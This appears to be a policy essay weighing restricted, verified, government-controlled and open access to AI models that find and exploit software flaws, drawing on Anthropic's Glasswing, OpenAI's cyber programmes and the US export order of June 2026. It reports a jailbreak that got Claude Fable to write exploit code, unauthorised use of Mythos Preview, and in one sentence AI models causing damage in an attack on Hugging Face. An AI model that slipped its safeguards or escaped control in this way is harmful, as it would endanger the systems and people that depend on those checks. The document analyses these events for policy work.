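Maintainers had thus patched about 12% of the reports they received. Some of the rest may be false alarms that need no patch, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review. But patching is slow. Many maintainers are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patches on the dashboard after its update in late August. The total rose to 629 by 2 November, or about three patches a day. At that rate the remaining 4,458 reports would take four years, while Anthropic estimated in June that defenders had 6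 to 12 months.

This weakens the head-start argument because attackers can still exploit a flaw that has been found but not fixed. If maintainers can fix only a hundred flaws before attackers catch up, a model that finds ten thousand protects no more people than one that finds the worst hundred. The extra findings help only if maintainers can tell which flaws to fix first, which requires accurate severity ratings. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared the ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3%.

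A backlog of unfixed flaws in important software is also dangerous because the list would be valuable to attackers if stolen. Even a patch exposes people who are slow to install it, because attackers can study the change to learn where the flaw was. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos make it much quicker to turn a known flaw into an attack.

Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* regard repair as the bottleneck. Slow repair is, if anything, a reason to give defenders a longer head start and to spend more of it on repairs. R Street concludes that finding and patching flaws is a better strategy than restricting access to the leading tools, but if everybody got the model at once, attackers would have it while even more flaws were open.

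There is also a case for choosing defenders by how quickly they can fix flaws. Companies that used Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks in the spring, largely because they were repairing their own code. This supports giving priority to those who own or maintain the code. It is weaker evidence for restricting the strongest models, because the product then ran on Opus 4.7, which was already generally available.

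### Mostly large American firms

All eleven of Anthropic's launch partners are American, and nearly all are very large companies. Early access may also give them a commercial advantage. The best defence of choosing them is that their software runs all over the world, so a hospital in Kenya benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows. The June expansion added utilities and foreign members, which addressed part of these objections.

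But a fix at the source solves only some of the hospital's problems. The open letter in August also blamed weak authentication, excessive permissions, badly configured systems and updates that nobody had installed. Microsoft can't fix those from a distance. The Lawfare analysis argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan to turn access into better defences for the organisations that need them most. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call both companies' programmes important but limited in scope, and want the US government to expand them.

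Anthropic (2026) moved in this direction on 8 October, when it launched a programme that sends engineers to work on site with the defenders of critical infrastructure. It also acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently. Critics of the original selection could fairly say that such help should have come in April. Still, their objection is mainly about what other help was needed alongside the chosen few, and it doesn't show that a different fifty organisations would have fixed more shared code.

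### Who has checked the results

Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic or its partners. Security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company withheld the details and asked the public to trust it. He also disputed the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. For the open-source scans, Anthropic instead publishes a hash of each finding, a code computed from the full report. When Anthropic later releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves that Anthropic had the finding earlier, but not that the flaw was serious or new. The 129,000 partner findings have no comparable public record.

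The results look weaker where outsiders have been able to check them. The security firms Anthropic hired confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that share includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). In November the company lowered some of its totals after finding many duplicates. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity ones. Curl is only one project, and Garrity, whose employer sells rival information about software flaws, still considers AI a valuable tool for finding them.

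Garrity also counted only 217 fixed findings in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard showed 629. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic withholds details until a disclosure period ends, but the company had not replied to the magazine's questions when the article appeared.

None of these counts measures whether successful attacks declined. Garrity said in August on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of flaws attackers exploit was not growing from year to year. That could mean restricting the strongest models held attackers back, or that the danger was smaller than Anthropic had feared. The data can't show which is true, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with Mythos in April.

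The partners have little control over how long their head start lasts. Outsiders have already used Mythos Preview without authorisation, and open-weight models keep improving. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concluded that controlled access may gain time but is unlikely to last. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools.

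## The case for wide access to verified users

Anthropic could choose its first fifty partners one by one, but nobody can choose hundreds of thousands of defenders that way. The alternative is to publish the checks and admit everyone who passes them. A hospital's two-person security team, a volunteer who maintains a code library and a researcher without an employer could then apply on the same terms as Microsoft.

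### What a short list of partners leaves undone

A fix at the source protects a hospital only after somebody installs it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed companies that run IT systems for other organisations. According to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), 45% of these companies took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 43% had done no security assessment in a full year.

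Attacks also typically begin before a patch exists. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, from the team that protects the EU's institutions, cites a Google estimate that the average time to exploit a newly disclosed flaw has fallen to minus seven days. Until the patch arrives, someone who runs or defends the system has to notice the intrusion, switch off the exposed service or block the attack on the network. An access list limited to the software's makers would include few of these people.

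The survey supports only part of this argument. Help Net Security notes that some firms are slow to patch because their own managers take too long to approve updates. A model that writes exploits won't speed up those approvals, but one that ranks flaws and tests patches might, and OpenAI's programme also covers that work.

No one can list in advance the people who will find the most important flaws. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, announced twelve previously unknown flaws. AISLE, a specialist security firm, says in *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* that its AI system found all twelve. It found them in the autumn and winter of 2025, before OpenAI or Anthropic had opened a cyber access programme. The case shows that a specialist firm can contribute a great deal to shared software, but it doesn't show that the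 firm needs a restricted model to do so.

### OpenAI's principles and Altman's criticism

When OpenAI launched its pilot in February 2026, it wanted capable models to strengthen organisations of all sizes, although researchers who needed the most permissive models still had to go through an invitation-only programme. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, published on 14 April 2026, turned this aim into three principles. The company would make the tools as widely available as it could while preventing misuse, release them in steps and learn from each, and support other defenders with grants and security software.

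Only the first principle conflicts with an invitation list. OpenAI wants to avoid arbitrary choices about who gets access for legitimate work, so it proposes "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, and plans to automate them over time. It does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

One of those claims is practical and hard to dispute, because no committee can read hundreds of thousands of applications. The other is about authority. An AI company has no special standing to decide whose systems deserve protection, and a published rule at least lets rejected applicants see what they lack. But OpenAI still writes the rule, and its April post relies on "trust signals" that it does not list, so applicants cannot tell from the post exactly what would be enough.

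OpenAI's announced scale of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams was a target, not a count of people admitted. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed the first organisations to sign up. The post makes the case for teams with nobody on duty when news of a flaw breaks on a Friday night. Yet eight of the 17 names are banks or asset managers, and five had been launch partners in Glasswing nine days earlier. The list doesn't prove that the programme was narrow, since individuals would not appear on it, but it shows that large firms were again among the first to sign up.

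OpenAI has also tried to reach small defenders without making them apply for a restricted model. By mid-April it had provided free security scanning to over 1,000 open-source projects. It says Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws, had helped fix more than 3,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was blunter. On the podcast Core Memory, he called the restricted release of Claude Mythos "fear marketing" and said that some people had long wanted to keep AI within a small group. Lee reported the remarks for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, citing a TechCrunch article of 21 April. Altman was criticising a competitor's product, and a week earlier his own company had limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. By August, OpenAI was issuing a similar warning about Astra. Altman's criticism also concerns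 Anthropic's motives, which have no bearing on whether Mythos was dangerous.

### Why checking the person can settle an ambiguous request

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens the general argument for verification with a question from biology about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system, and the wording alone doesn't show which of them is asking.

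Evžen Wybitul, of ETH Zurich, finds this problem in the usual safeguards. Refusal training and filters can take some account of context, but nearly all of it comes from the user, who can make it up. An attacker can also split a forbidden request into a series of ordinary questions and get an answer to each.

Wybitul therefore wants developers to also consider facts about the user that are hard to fabricate. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what verification each one requires. In his example, anyone can get basic knowledge about pathogens, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer in a restricted category, the system checks whether the user has the required credential. If the classifier is unsure about the category, the system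 can log the answer and review it before the user sees it.

The identity check would cost less than $2 per user. It is mainly meant to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators, since a passport doesn't show why someone is asking. The certificate is meant to show that the user can handle dangerous material responsibly.

The scheme can be used in two ways, and they have different costs:

- **To reduce wrongful refusals**, a developer asks for verification only where the model would otherwise have refused. Legitimate users lose nothing, because they can still accept the refusal.
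- **To stop harmful answers that now get through**, a developer puts knowledge that is currently open behind a check. This inconveniences honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he cites an existing filter that wrongly refuses about 0.5%.

Wybitul calls the first use a strict improvement, which is true for honest users, but the exemption also admits any malicious user who can pass the check. He answers that developers can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of them, but he has not tested this, and the whole framework is a proposal. Strict checks also narrow access by shutting out honest people who lack the paperwork. Wybitul acknowledges that some certificates don't exist in every country and suggests manual approval for people who can't get them, which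 brings back some of the discretion that published criteria were supposed to remove. He also warns that linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance.

Differential access can also allow wide access for verified users when the risk is moderate. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes giving many verified researchers, including academics and people who report flaws through bug bounty programmes, a model that writes proof-of-concept exploits, with more logging and monitoring.

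### What public agencies and a specialist firm have found

| Defender | Result | Models | Route to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | Four flaws, all fixed | OpenAI | Months of requests to OpenAI |
| ENISA and CERT-EU | Review of 27 software projects | Several, including OpenAI's | Daybreak for the OpenAI models |
| CERT Polska | Six flaws in router software | GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI programme for government agencies |
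| AISLE | Twelve flaws in OpenSSL | The firm's own AI system | Work done before the programmes opened |

The Polish case had the most immediate consequences. CERT Polska, Poland's national cyberattack response team, reported six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's routers. Its *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited* (2026) says that attackers had been combining two of the flaws since at least 2 September to take full control of devices without logging in. MikroTik released patches on 3 September, and CERT Polska confirmed that the patches stopped the attacks it had seen. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* (2026) reported that a scan two days later found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices that accepted the kind of remote login under attack. The scan did not check how many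 of them were vulnerable.

CERT Polska's *MikroTrick* (2026) explains that the researchers identified one of the two flaws only after MikroTik had released the patches, by comparing the old and new code and reading logs that users had posted online. This took them less than an hour, but attackers were already using the flaw. OpenAI gives the researchers much of the credit because they directed the work and tested each finding on real systems.

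ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws. The most serious was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking software flaws. The program accepted account recovery links that had already been used, so an attacker could reuse one to reset the password and take over the account. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that the EU got access in July after months of asking.

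The joint review by ENISA and CERT-EU gives the best indication of accuracy. By OpenAI's account of the November report, maintainers assessed 88 possible issues and confirmed 95% of them. That is far better than the curl maintainer's experience with Glasswing reports. But the 95% covers all the models that the agencies tested, not just OpenAI's. It also excludes any issues that maintainers had not yet assessed, and it doesn't show how serious the confirmed ones were.

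These results are a good argument against limiting access to fifty mostly American organisations, but they are weaker evidence for open application. The agencies got in through negotiation or a special programme, and a cautious selector would probably have picked them too. When Poland became the third European country to gain access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, in July, the state research institute NASK announced that the country had joined an "elite group", CentrumXP reported. The case for wide access depends heavily on individuals whom OpenAI admits through an automated identity check, and none of the four results came from such a person.

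### More accounts to protect, and rules that attackers can learn

Every verified user has a login that someone could steal. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI announced that individuals using its most permissive models would need phishing-resistant logins. Organisations could instead attest that they already had such protection. The rule is sensible, but the defenders who most need help are often the least able to protect an account. A company that hasn't assessed its own security for a year may also fail to notice an intruder using its access.

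Another weakness of objective criteria is that publishing them lets criminals, as well as honest applicants, see what to prepare. The facts that a computer can check most easily are often the easiest to arrange in advance. A criminal without a record can present a genuine passport, and anyone can register a company and wait a year. Vague criteria are harder to prepare for, but they allow the arbitrary decisions that OpenAI wants to avoid.

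Defenders of wide access can reply that an impostor in the lower tier doesn't get much. OpenAI's example with the flaw in React shows where it set the limit in May. GPT-5.5 wrote a working exploit for a verified user, but when asked to run it against a live website, it declined and offered to help check the user's own systems instead. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, complied. This limit protects less than it seems to, because a user who has the exploit can run it without the model's help. It is more useful against people who could not adapt the code to a real target, or against long operations in which the model would have to carry out most of the steps.

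### How the two companies converged

The companies were less far apart than they looked in April. By then OpenAI had already written that models trained to be more permissive needed "more restrictive deployments", and it later offered both GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber to selected defenders first.

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. In September it gave ENISA access to Mythos 5 after negotiations with Brussels, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). A month later it opened its lowest tier to applications from organisations and individuals. By autumn both companies had a fairly broad lower tier that defenders could apply to join and a small top tier with far fewer restrictions.

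Much of the April dispute was therefore about how dangerous a particular model was and how well its filters worked. Both companies admit more people when they think the filters would limit what an impostor could do. They still differ in which models they offer in the lower tier.

OpenAI's objection to deciding centrally who gets access now applies to its own top level as much as to Anthropic's. In July, the European Commission announced a plan to help set the terms by working with ENISA on a "European blueprint" with conditions for access by public and private organisations, as The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reported.

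## The case for government control over access

A developer writes the rules and judges the applicants itself, whether it picks defenders one by one or publishes criteria for everybody. In June 2026 the US government took the decision about who gets access away from Anthropic for 18 days and asked OpenAI to share it.

### Why a company may be the wrong judge

If a vetted customer misuses a hacking model, most of the victims will be people who never dealt with the developer, such as the patients of a hospital whose systems go down. The developer may lose some of its reputation, but it bears little of the damage, and it earns money from every customer it admits. Withdrawing a model can also cost a company a great deal. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public weeks before the June dispute, at a valuation above $900 billion, according to a Bloomberg report republished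 by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That is a good reason not to leave the judgement of risk to Anthropic alone, though it doesn't show that Anthropic misjudged it. A strict developer may also lose customers to a lax one unless the same rule binds both.

Governments also know things that developers don't. Anthropic can check a passport or a business registration, but it will rarely discover that a company with genuine papers is working for a foreign intelligence service. An intelligence agency might know this but be unable to publish it without exposing a source. A public authority could also track applicants across the whole industry, so that someone expelled by one developer could not simply apply to another.

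A government can help defenders whom companies have little commercial reason to seek out. In June President Trump told federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest AI models where appropriate. He also ordered that a clearinghouse check reported software flaws, decide which to fix first and coordinate patch distribution. Slow repair was the main weakness in Glasswing's results, and no single developer can organise repairs for a whole country.

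These are good reasons to involve a public authority, but they depend on that authority acting for the public. Governments have their own interests in these models, including having intelligence agencies use them. Voters can hold officials to account only for decisions they know about.

### The voluntary federal programme

Both instructions come from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order also told several agencies to design a voluntary testing programme for developers. A developer would ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. If the model qualified, the developer could let the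 government examine it for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner got it. The developer and the government would then choose the first partners together.

A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days for that head start, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Section 3 of the order, which sets up the programme, does not authorise officials to require a licence for releasing an AI model, but it does not forbid them to use powers they already have under other laws. The agencies had 60 days to work out the details, so no agreed procedure existed when a dispute broke out ten days after the order.

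### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable, a filtered version of the same model, went to the public, while Mythos went to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. With it, they got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

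At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

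Customer vetting would not have solved this quickly, because checking a business doesn't establish the citizenship of everyone who works there. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, points out that a company's internal software may also pass employees' requests to a model automatically. The employer would then have to trace which programs used Fable and which foreign staff or contractors used those programs.

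The two sides gave different accounts of the danger. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

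If Anthropic's tests are right, the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but the tests don't show what else a determined attacker might have obtained with the same method. The government's case is harder to assess because the government at first gave Anthropic only verbal evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control office, later told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his office had done that analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards used before and after the dispute and agreed that both were extremely strong.

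Even if the jailbreak was as serious as officials believed, nationality was a poor basis for deciding who got access. The order as written would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while cutting off a hospital's security team in Canada. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work.

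### Deemed exports and remote access to a model

Commerce could single out foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule. The rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer in Texas who gives controlled blueprints to an Indian colleague in the next office may therefore need the same licence as one who sends them to India. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that foreigners who are lawful residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons.

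Lutnick applied the rule through an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

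It is doubtful whether using Fable counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model stays on a server. The Commerce Department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress in June, would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers think the department needs new authority.

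Commerce could respond that access is as good as a transfer because of distillation, in which a foreign laboratory asks a model vast numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned about distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

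The other argument comes from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the government's authority plausible. He has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. This argument is stronger because the user does receive the answer. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole and named no item that their answers would help to develop.

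Another weakness of the second legal ground is that it concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the order applied to foreigners from every country. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick let organisations on a list use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The list covered around 100 organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list at any time.

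The model with fewer filters returned first, while the heavily filtered public model stayed blocked. That makes sense only if the government was now relying on who the users were. Commerce had replaced a rule about nationality with a list of trusted organisations, much like Anthropic's list for Glasswing, but a cabinet secretary controlled it.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the commitments on which his letter relied. Anthropic had agreed to:

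- detect and address security risks proactively;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick can bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

Anthropic published more specific promises. Before releasing a model that advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the method from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter interrupts harmless programming work more often, so the settlement inconveniences ordinary users too.

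None of the published commitments lets the government approve individual customers. Yet on the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on when to readmit the other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. It no longer needed a licence to readmit them, but it had good reason not to provoke another order.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still restricted. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

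OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies and said a wider release would follow within weeks. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents the limit as voluntary and short-term, and says only that the company had told the government who was taking part. But Sam Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder, which cited an article in The Information.

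OpenAI had little practical freedom to refuse, since Anthropic had lost its two best models two weeks earlier. In July a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary programme. He replied that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. The programme is therefore formally voluntary, but developers who decline to take part risk export controls.

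The request also had a drawback for defenders. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as below the Critical level for hacking. It objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from the people who need them and should not become "the long-term default". The objection also served the company's interest in selling the model widely, but the practical problem is real. Officials can consider 20 companies one at a time, but wider access would leave them, like the developers, with too many applicants to consider individually.

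### Joint review of Anthropic's top tier

Anthropic's Specialized Access tier involves the government more narrowly and is better suited to what officials know. In early December 2026, Anthropic was still reviewing every application for this tier together with the US government. The government may know whether an applicant really is responsible for testing critical systems and whether a hostile state has an interest in the applicant.

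Anthropic sets no target for how long these reviews take. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier can use it in the meantime, which reduces the harm from a slow decision. The published rules don't specify what the government checks or whether it can overrule Anthropic. This matters most to foreign applicants. For example, a European grid operator that wants the most permissive tier has to satisfy officials in Washington who don't have to explain their decisions to it.

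### Anthropic's demand for a statutory process

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the order, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but called for this to happen through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued days earlier for such a power, with guardrails against arbitrary use.

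The June order falls well short of that standard. Lutnick sent it privately without giving reasons, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg published a copy four days later. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, did not have to approve it. The order applied to one company, although Anthropic's tests found the same abilities in a competitor's model. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply to everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises Rozenshtein's argument, also mentions open political hostility towards Anthropic. Without a published test, nobody can tell whether that hostility influenced the decision.

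Officials can reply that legislation is slow and that a serious jailbreak may need a response the same day. The June order was also reversible, whereas nobody can take back what attackers have already learned from a model. This justifies letting the government act before it explains its decision, but not withholding the explanation altogether. A law could allow an immediate suspension and then require the government to give reasons within days, show its evidence to an independent reviewer and lift the suspension if the evidence is inadequate.

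Such a reviewer would need an agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is, and none existed in June. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
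- how easily others can find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first point. The proposal would at least have made both sides argue about the same facts. But companies that sell or host these models are writing it, so a public body would have to set the score at which the government may intervene. The executive order leaves its threshold to the NSA, which uses a classified test. Keeping the test questions secret helps stop developers from training for them, but a secret threshold gives developers and their customers no warning of when the government will act.

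### Later proposals and the view from Europe

Kessler expected the government to write more rules on the release of powerful models, though he also told the committee that more regulation doesn't mean more national security. In August a Democratic congressman called for a kill switch in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), mainly in response to the attack on Hugging Face, in which the models themselves did the damage. A power to shut down a model that escapes control could be useful, but it would not settle which customers should have the model. Similarly, the Remote Access Security Act would make clear that Commerce may control remote access, but it would not determine who should get it.

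Some European lawmakers also spoke of a "kill switch" in June, but they meant Washington's ability to cut off European users. They saw it as a reason for the EU to develop its own AI. The European Commission's planned blueprint for access, announced in July, would give European bodies a say in the conditions, but it cannot guarantee access to an American model that the US government restricts.

The British government has influence at an earlier stage. Its AI Security Institute was among the organisations that tested Fable's safeguards before release, and it has examined earlier Anthropic filters under an agreement with the company. This work can make a model harder to misuse, but it gives the institute no say in which customers Anthropic admits.

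## The case for open access instead of vetting

Companies and governments that vet users disagree about who should draw up the list of approved users, while others think there should be no list. Some of these critics would have a developer keep a model on its own servers but give every customer the same capability. Others go further and would have it publish the model's weights. Both positions draw on a long tradition in computer security of publishing attack tools and details of flaws so that defenders can test their own systems.

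### Giving everyone the same tools

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this case on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had a superhuman AI for hacking, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had it, systems would become more secure than they are today because it would help people harden and update them. He adds that giving people these skills is how society protects the "long tail of systems", the many small ones that no chosen group of defenders will get to.

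The thought experiment leaves out what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to do, which is to give the capability to many vetted defenders. It also barely covers the months between a model's release and the repair of the systems it can attack. Zuckerberg's answer is that AI companies should give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can secure critical systems early. Like vetted access, this would give defenders a head start, but he doesn't want the public to wait for it. Meta, whose business is to put AI in the hands of billions of people, plans to open only some of its models. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day of the essay, Meta announced a small open-source model, Muse Glimmer, and promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2.

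Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in the security industry, wrote *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* after the US government's June order against Anthropic. He recalls that the testers his employers paid to break in succeeded alarmingly often. He argues that attackers therefore already have enough ways in, and that defenders are short of labour. AI agents could provide that labour, but somebody first has to turn the models into reliable tools. Saxe expects the ideas to come from hobbyists, graduate students and security engineers at thousands of companies, and an access list would leave out most of these people.

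Saxe's main evidence is that AI tools have not so far produced a surge in successful attacks. The restrictions themselves may explain this, as they may explain Garrity's count of exploited flaws. Saxe says he would support locking down a model if the evidence ever justified it.

### The dispute over Metasploit

Saxe cites Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits with the software to aim and run them, as proof that open tools favour defenders. HD Moore created it in 2003. He told GCN (2012) that only malicious hackers had such tools at the time and that he wanted to put everyone "on the same footing". Defenders benefited in August 2012, for example, when attackers were exploiting a Java flaw that potentially affected billions of devices. The Metasploit project wrote its own exploit for the flaw and, when Oracle released a patch, used that exploit to confirm that the patch worked.

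The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and later also defended it on political grounds. Rapid7 (2012) argued that vendors who sell exploits only to certain groups impose their own value judgement on society, because they decide which governments can buy the exploits and which dissidents are refused. The same objection applies to an AI developer's access list.

Moore also claimed that "the bad guys don't use Metasploit", since they had their own tools and nearly all of Metasploit's exploits had already appeared in real attacks. Later evidence contradicts this. Tad Heppner of the security company Sophos reported in *How I learned to stop worrying and love 'grey hat' tools* that components taken from or inspired by Metasploit appeared in 73% of the 2019 incidents in which Sophos detected any testing tool. Some of those incidents were authorised tests, which Sophos often couldn't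 tell apart from attacks.

The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) describes how Paul Litvak of the security firm Intezer searched malware samples for code from 80 public projects. He found that attackers of every level reused this code, including ransomware gangs and government agencies. Turla, a sophisticated group, had used Metasploit for the first step of its intrusions for two years, so if an attack failed, investigators found only a tool that anybody could have used.

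Reuse can also help defenders, because they can learn to recognise public code. Intezer searched for code from a public library and found almost undetected tools that the hacking group Lazarus had built with it. Litvak himself remained undecided about open tools because he knew of no hard data on their benefits. Saxe is right that supporters of openness won the argument, in that these tools are still freely available, but their availability doesn't show that the tools prevented more harm than they caused.

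The security expert Richard Bejtlich thought free attack tools did more harm than good. He asked why the developers of Empire, one such tool, kept improving something they expected criminals to use. In *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, Daniel Miessler sides with those who reply that defenders often don't take a threat seriously until a colleague demonstrates it with such a tool.

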